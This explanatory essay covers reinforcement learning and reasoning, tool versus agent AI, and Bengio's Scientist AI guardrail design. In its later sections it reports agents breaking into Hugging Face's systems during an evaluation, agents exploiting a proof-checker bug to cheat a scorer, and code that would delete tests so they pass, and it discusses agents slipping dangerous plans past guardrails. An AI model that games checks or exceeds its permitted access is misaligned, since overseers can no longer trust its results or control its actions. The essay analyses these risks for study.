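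Another difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, at least one chain was valid. Luck is less of a concern for the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

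Even so, one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. Its method was sound, but checking only the final answer can't show whether a solution got there by luck.

A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), had a similar result. It examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so none had been beyond its ability.

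Yue and colleagues found that distillation, a form of training by prediction, did expand what a model could solve. In distillation, a model learns to predict a stronger model's chains of thought. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The new reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned partly by reward.

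### Why the first success matters

Many of these studies use GRPO, a reward algorithm that has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares them. The weight of each answer in training is

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of eight answers is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight 99.2% of the time.

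*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary reward training tends to stay within the base model's range because the problems that most require new reasoning produce no successful attempts to reinforce. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because every game has a winner and the opponent is always about equally strong.

Reward training can also make a model use a rare but successful approach even less often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the drop in pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) at large k to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Suppose the base model uses the right approach to such a problem 2% of the time. Eight attempts will all miss that approach 85% of the time, and training may then make other approaches more common. If the right one falls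 to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from 99% to 23%.

### Better sampling instead of training

If reward training mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescales the results. Lowering the temperature instead applies the power to each token's probability separately, which can lead to different choices.

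For example, suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%. The other two begin with B and have a probability of 30% each. With α = 4, power sampling gives the first answer 61% of the time, because it is the most probable whole answer. Sampling token by token at the equivalent temperature of 1/4 gives it only 16% of the time, because B is the more probable first token.

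Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the method. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and tends to keep the new version if the base model considers it more probable. This needs no reward and no checker, but it generates about nine times as many tokens. (*Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.)

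On 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Reward training raised its score to 78.5%, and a low temperature alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain. On programming, power sampling scored 57.3% and the reward-trained model scored 53.7%, but the reward training had used only mathematics. Karan and Du report their largest lead over reward training on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, but reward training had lowered that model's programming score, so the comparison is weak.

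These gains largely disappeared in a test from October 2026. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a newer base model, on 120 AIME problems. Reward training raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, while a version of power sampling scored 9.8%. Power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, often because the model began repeating itself. On the easier set of 500 problems, power sampling achieved less than a fifth of the gain from reward training.

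Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They ran the base model and the reward-trained model side by side. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the reward-trained model's token, and they sampled every other token from the base model. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

The first replacement was always the word "Alright", because the reward-trained model almost always opened that way. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. Rules that inserted words such as "Wait" later did not recover the rest. The mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model, so it kept more of the base model's variety.

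Prediction had therefore taught the base model to carry out most of the steps. But reward training had taught the other model when to switch to a different approach, and nobody has replaced those decisions with a simple rule. Although the borrowed words were few, they nearly doubled the average length of a response, since each one changed what the base model wrote next.

### Solutions that the base model almost never finds

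Other researchers have reported that reward training can add abilities that a base model lacks even with many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites ProRL, a method that continues reward training for much longer than usual. ProRL improved a model on puzzles that its base model did badly on. The paper's own test uses families of artificial problems that call for unfamiliar strategies. Reward training in stages brought the model to 100% success on one family.

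The cleanest experiments also control the first stage of training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer to predict chains of simple rewriting steps, in which one group of symbols replaces another. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct answers, without a penalty for wrong ones, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

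They found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a model the same size as the one Zhang and colleagues used, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After reward training, the model found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It had learned to combine several small steps into one and could use the combined steps on new variables. However, in the rewriting experiments, such strategies emerged only if the first stage had taught the model to organise its simple steps into procedures.

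*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. Because errors add up over a long solution, a modest improvement in each step can make the whole solution far more likely to succeed. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Reward training could achieve this improvement by practising on shorter problems, where the model already succeeds often enough to learn. The training would then only sharpen existing skills, but a whole class of practically impossible problems would become solvable.

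Total scores can hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training and finds that some become solvable within 256 attempts for the first time. As training continues, losses on other problems increasingly cancel out these gains. A model can therefore gain new abilities even if its pass@256 falls, although the fall does show that it lost others.

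The strict claim that every solution was "already in the base model" is almost trivial, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero and would eventually write any proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts. That is a good argument for the problems they tested, but it doesn't apply to a problem that the base model would need a billion attempts to solve and the reward-trained model would need ten.

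Multiple attempts are also of little use without a way to find the correct one. A base model that solves 69% of problems within 256 attempts is useful if a program can test the answers. But a person who asks it a question and reads one reply gets the right answer 10% of the time. Reward training more than doubled that rate, which makes the model more capable for that person.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of reward training depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. On tasks the model already solves, reward training mostly makes it more reliable, and new behaviour may appear on tasks at the limit of its ability. This fits the evidence better than either general claim. On this view, prediction still has a large role, because the base model has to come close enough to a solution to earn its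 first rewards.

### The shares of computation

In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated that, even for a chatbot, 99.9% of the computation used to build the system goes into next-token prediction. He made the estimate in the comments under *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, as part of a wider case for separating intelligence from agency. He reasoned that training takes an enormous number of small adjustments, and a model can't make that many if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. A recorded text of 10,000 tokens provides nearly 10,000 scored predictions, but a chain of thought of the same length may receive only a single score of 1 or 0.

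That estimate is now out of date for reasoning models. DeepSeek's published figures for R1 imply that the stages after its base model, V3, took roughly 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the total, compared with 2.8 million hours for V3. For a later model, V3.2, the company put the cost of these stages at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as on the same scale as pre-training. Companies count different stages, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but reward training has clearly become a major expense.

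The share of computation used for reward training doesn't measure how much ability it adds. In the study by Yue and colleagues, 150 steps of reward training more than doubled the score on a single attempt. AlphaGo Zero was never trained to predict human moves, yet it became stronger than the earlier versions that were. Training that changes a few decisions can make a large difference, even if it is brief, when those decisions affect everything after them. Long training may only make a model slightly more reliable.

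### Research mathematics in 2026

The strongest systems now produce research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI cautions that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The systems behind work like this combine prediction from a vast amount of text with reward training, long chains of thought and software tools. Their results therefore don't prove that reward training creates new abilities, even though few people would expect a base model to write a new theorem. A proof checker can also make up for a very low success rate by picking out the rare correct proof. To separate these contributions, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts, then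 see which theorems it proved. Outsiders can't run that comparison because the company doesn't release the base models behind its leading systems. This is why so much of the evidence comes from open models with a few billion parameters.

Even if reward training clearly added abilities, that wouldn't show that a capable system has to act when people use it. The reward-trained mathematics models in these studies learned partly by trial and error, but in use they are still oracles that receive a question, write an answer and stop. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games, yet a person can show it a position, look at the moves it rates highly, and then play a different one.

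## Can a non-agentic system compete with an agent?

People who ask an AI system for help usually want a result rather than advice on how to get one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern bases his economic argument on this preference. A driver would rather reach the destination without driving, and a trader would rather have the profit than an excellent tip that expires within microseconds. Gwern therefore expects people to choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but thinks the pressure toward them will always remain.

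### When a person approves each step

A tool also works more slowly than an agent if a person has to approve everything it proposes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a person takes a share h of the time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a task takes an hour: the machine works for 30 minutes, and a person spends 30 minutes checking its steps. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the task takes 33 minutes. Even if the machine takes no time, the person still needs 30 minutes, so making the machine faster can at most double the output.

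A company can hire more people to approve steps, but this doesn't make each task cheaper. If reviewers cost $60 an hour and each task needs half an hour of review, every task costs at least $30, however cheap the machine becomes. Checking only one task in ten would cut the average review cost to $3, but the other nine would run without approval, so the tool would be acting as an agent for most of its work.

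Human review can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors but also overrules 5% of its correct decisions. If the system is right 90% of the time, the review raises its accuracy to 90.5%. If the system is right 98% of the time, the same review lowers its accuracy to 94.1%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a reviewer who prevents a rare disaster can be worth keeping even if most of their other corrections are wrong.

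Stuart Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool, which may be more capable than anything else they own. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

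Armstrong's argument applies to a system that searches all possible plans for the most effective one. Users could rule out plans that give the system more control, but they would have to recognise such plans and accept less effective ones. The argument is weaker for a pure predictor, which doesn't rank plans unless somebody asks it which would work best.

### Borrowed intelligence and bounded services

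Boaz Barak argues in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* that intelligence doesn't have to belong to an agent. A language model can provide intelligence to whoever uses it, as a forklift provides strength to its driver. The user supplies the goal and remains the agent.

The idea that a model's goal can come from outside it is a good reply to the claim that a capable system must have goals of its own. It doesn't answer the argument about speed, because someone still has to direct the model. It also suggests that a non-agentic model is easy to turn into part of an agent, since a program can supply the goal as easily as a person can.

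Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expected general capability to come from many services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a machine part, another test it, and a third translate the manual. Developing new services would also be a bounded task, so the collection could grow to cover almost any kind of work without any single system pursuing a broad, long-term goal.

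Drexler allowed for agents, since a service can take actions while it performs a bounded task. He thought that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. For example, if a company's directors spend a day choosing among excellent plans that each take a year to carry out, removing the directors would save less than 0.3% of the time. Human approval slows work substantially only when people have to approve many small steps.

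This approach requires coordination, since a person or program has to decide which service to run next and what to do when one fails. If people make all of these decisions, they may again limit how fast the work goes. If a program makes them for months in pursuit of one goal, the collection of services is acting as an agent. Bounded services therefore compete best on work that can be divided into pieces whose results are easy to check.

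### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI, the proposed system that estimates probabilities without goals, keeps prediction and action in separate parts. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested using it to help scientists, check agents' proposed actions, and help build more capable AI safely. They argued that designing experiments requires only probability estimates, not an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

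Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to each of the two coins that agree 90% of the time being the cause of the other. Setting X to 1 would then provide, on average, about 0.15 bits of information about which coin is the cause. Ordinary code can calculate this figure for every possible experiment and list the most informative ones, and a person can decide which to run.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version of the design. The first step is to rewrite the training data so that direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs appear as statements of fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said it, usually with the source and date. For example, a website's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the website published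 this claim.

The predictor then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all the data. When a record contains a claim, a second component, the Explainer, lists possible reasons why someone made it, and one of these must be that the claim is true. The predictor estimates the probability of each explanation.

For example, suppose a company says that its new drug works. Before any evidence, the chance that it works is 20%. The company would make this claim 90% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. A model that predicts the company's words gives the claim a probability of

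0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82

The probability that the drug works, once the company has said so, is only

(0.2 × 0.9) / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

If an independent trial then reports success, which has an 80% chance of happening if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, the probability that the drug works rises to about 69%. A language model may learn these relationships too, but it is trained to predict the company's words, while Scientist AI is trained to estimate whether the drug works.

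The predictor can answer a question immediately, or the Explainer can first propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of statements. People can read these statements as an explanation of the answer.

Training uses a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward a predictor, or choose one version over another, based on what happens after people use its answers. They can record these outcomes and include them in the data for a later training run. A model's answers could therefore still have a slower influence by changing the text that later models learn from, but the later data should at least record those answers as claims rather than facts.

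The last part of the design is ordinary code that decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate the chance of some specified harm H if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a limit that the developers choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the difference between the logits is about 1.1, so with α set at 0.5 the code would withhold the answer. This check is called a guardrail.

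The code makes other choices by written rules that people can inspect. For example, if two forecasts would each come true once published, it can publish the one that leads to less harm. The code also handles any use of tools. It can get a proposed action from a separate, untrusted agent, then use the predictor to estimate how dangerous that action is. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

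### What the safety theorem assumes

Training could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers.

To limit the chance of this, they group possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

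P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C × R, and the average across all the bands can't be higher. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But if C is a billion, the upper bound is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

The safety argument therefore depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000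 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, errors often have a common cause. A predictor that doesn't recognise one form of emotional manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 1,000 within a band had this weakness, R would be at least 0.001. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be so rare if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

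They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors with similar losses, and if they found many, that would show that the estimate of R was too low. A search that found none wouldn't prove that R was small, especially since a randomly initialised network almost never has the low loss of a trained one.

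Even a perfect predictor might not make the system safe. Suppose the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log odds of harm by 0.05. Each increase is below a limit of 0.5 per answer, but if the increases add up, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that harm won't accumulate this way. The theorem's guarantee is also based on the chance of harm that an ideal predictor would infer from the data, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data doesn't reveal.

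Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten data retains everything needed for next-token prediction, but their paper presents no trained predictor, so it has no test scores to compare with those of existing language models. The paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no algorithm, and it leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. The design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to pay for a new training run before they knew how well it performed.

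### What agents achieved and cost in 2026

Agents, by contrast, had a measurable record. METR estimated that the best model of May 2026 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 16 hours. If an agent needs 500 commands for such a task and a person takes a minute to approve each one, the approvals take more than eight hours, so the person finishes at most about twice as fast as by working alone.

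The saving is larger if the person checks only the finished work instead of each step, and this takes two hours. Half of the attempts fail, so each success requires about four hours of checking, a quarter of the time the task would take by hand. This advantage disappears if checking takes as long as doing the work.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of work on a much larger scale. In one, AI rewrote Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 35 forty-hour weeks just to read that much code. Automatic tests make such projects practical because they can check much of the result without a person.

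McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Some may be doing so partly because their competitors are.

The drawbacks of agency also became more visible. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In August and again in September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing parts of its training while it strengthened its safeguards.

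Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are unlikely to be isolated accidents. Developers give a group of agents a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When ordinary methods fail, the agents try others, including some the scorer's designers never anticipated. In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, one agent found a bug in a proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

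A predictor without tools could not have broken into another company's systems, although it could have written instructions for doing so. This safety has economic value, but the buyer of an agent may not consider it. Suppose an agent saves its user $20 per task but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $5 million in damage. The expected damage is $50 per task, so the agent costs more than it saves. If somebody else bears the damage, the user still gains $20 and has a reason to choose the agent. Wide adoption therefore doesn't prove that agents are better overall.

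### A predictor inside a loop of code

Researchers disagree about whether a system that only answers questions is already an agent. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system is an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its answers are actions. They warn that a system whose goal is to minimise its future prediction errors would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking easier questions. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by training on a fixed dataset.

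A system is easier to classify when its code uses predictions to choose actions. Suppose a program that repairs software lists several possible changes, uses a predictor to estimate the chance that each will make the tests pass, and makes the change with the highest estimate. The whole program is an agent, although the predictor inside it can be non-agentic.

Keeping the goal in the code makes it easier to inspect, but the goal may still be a bad one. If the options include deleting the tests so that nothing can fail, an honest predictor may give that option a 99% chance of success, compared with 80% for a real repair. The code will then delete the tests unless a rule forbids it. The guardrail helps only if its definition of harm covers this case. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem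 by itself.

Repeated proposals make it more likely that the guardrail will let a dangerous plan through. Suppose it misses 1% of dangerous plans, and an agent proposes 100 of them with independent chances of being missed. The probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. An agent that learns which plans pass could raise that probability further. The safety theorem doesn't cover deliberate attempts to fool the predictor.

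A guardrail would still check actions much faster than a person. If each check takes a tenth as long as the action it examines, the agent's output falls by only about 9%. A non-agentic predictor could therefore be commercially useful as part of an agent, even if customers didn't want to use it alone. They would give up some speed for protection, though nobody yet knows how much protection they would get.

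Genewein and colleagues conclude that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because human feedback is slow and expensive and developers are under pressure to use less of it. This is a forecast about what people will build, and it could be wrong if accidents make autonomy more expensive or governments restrict it.
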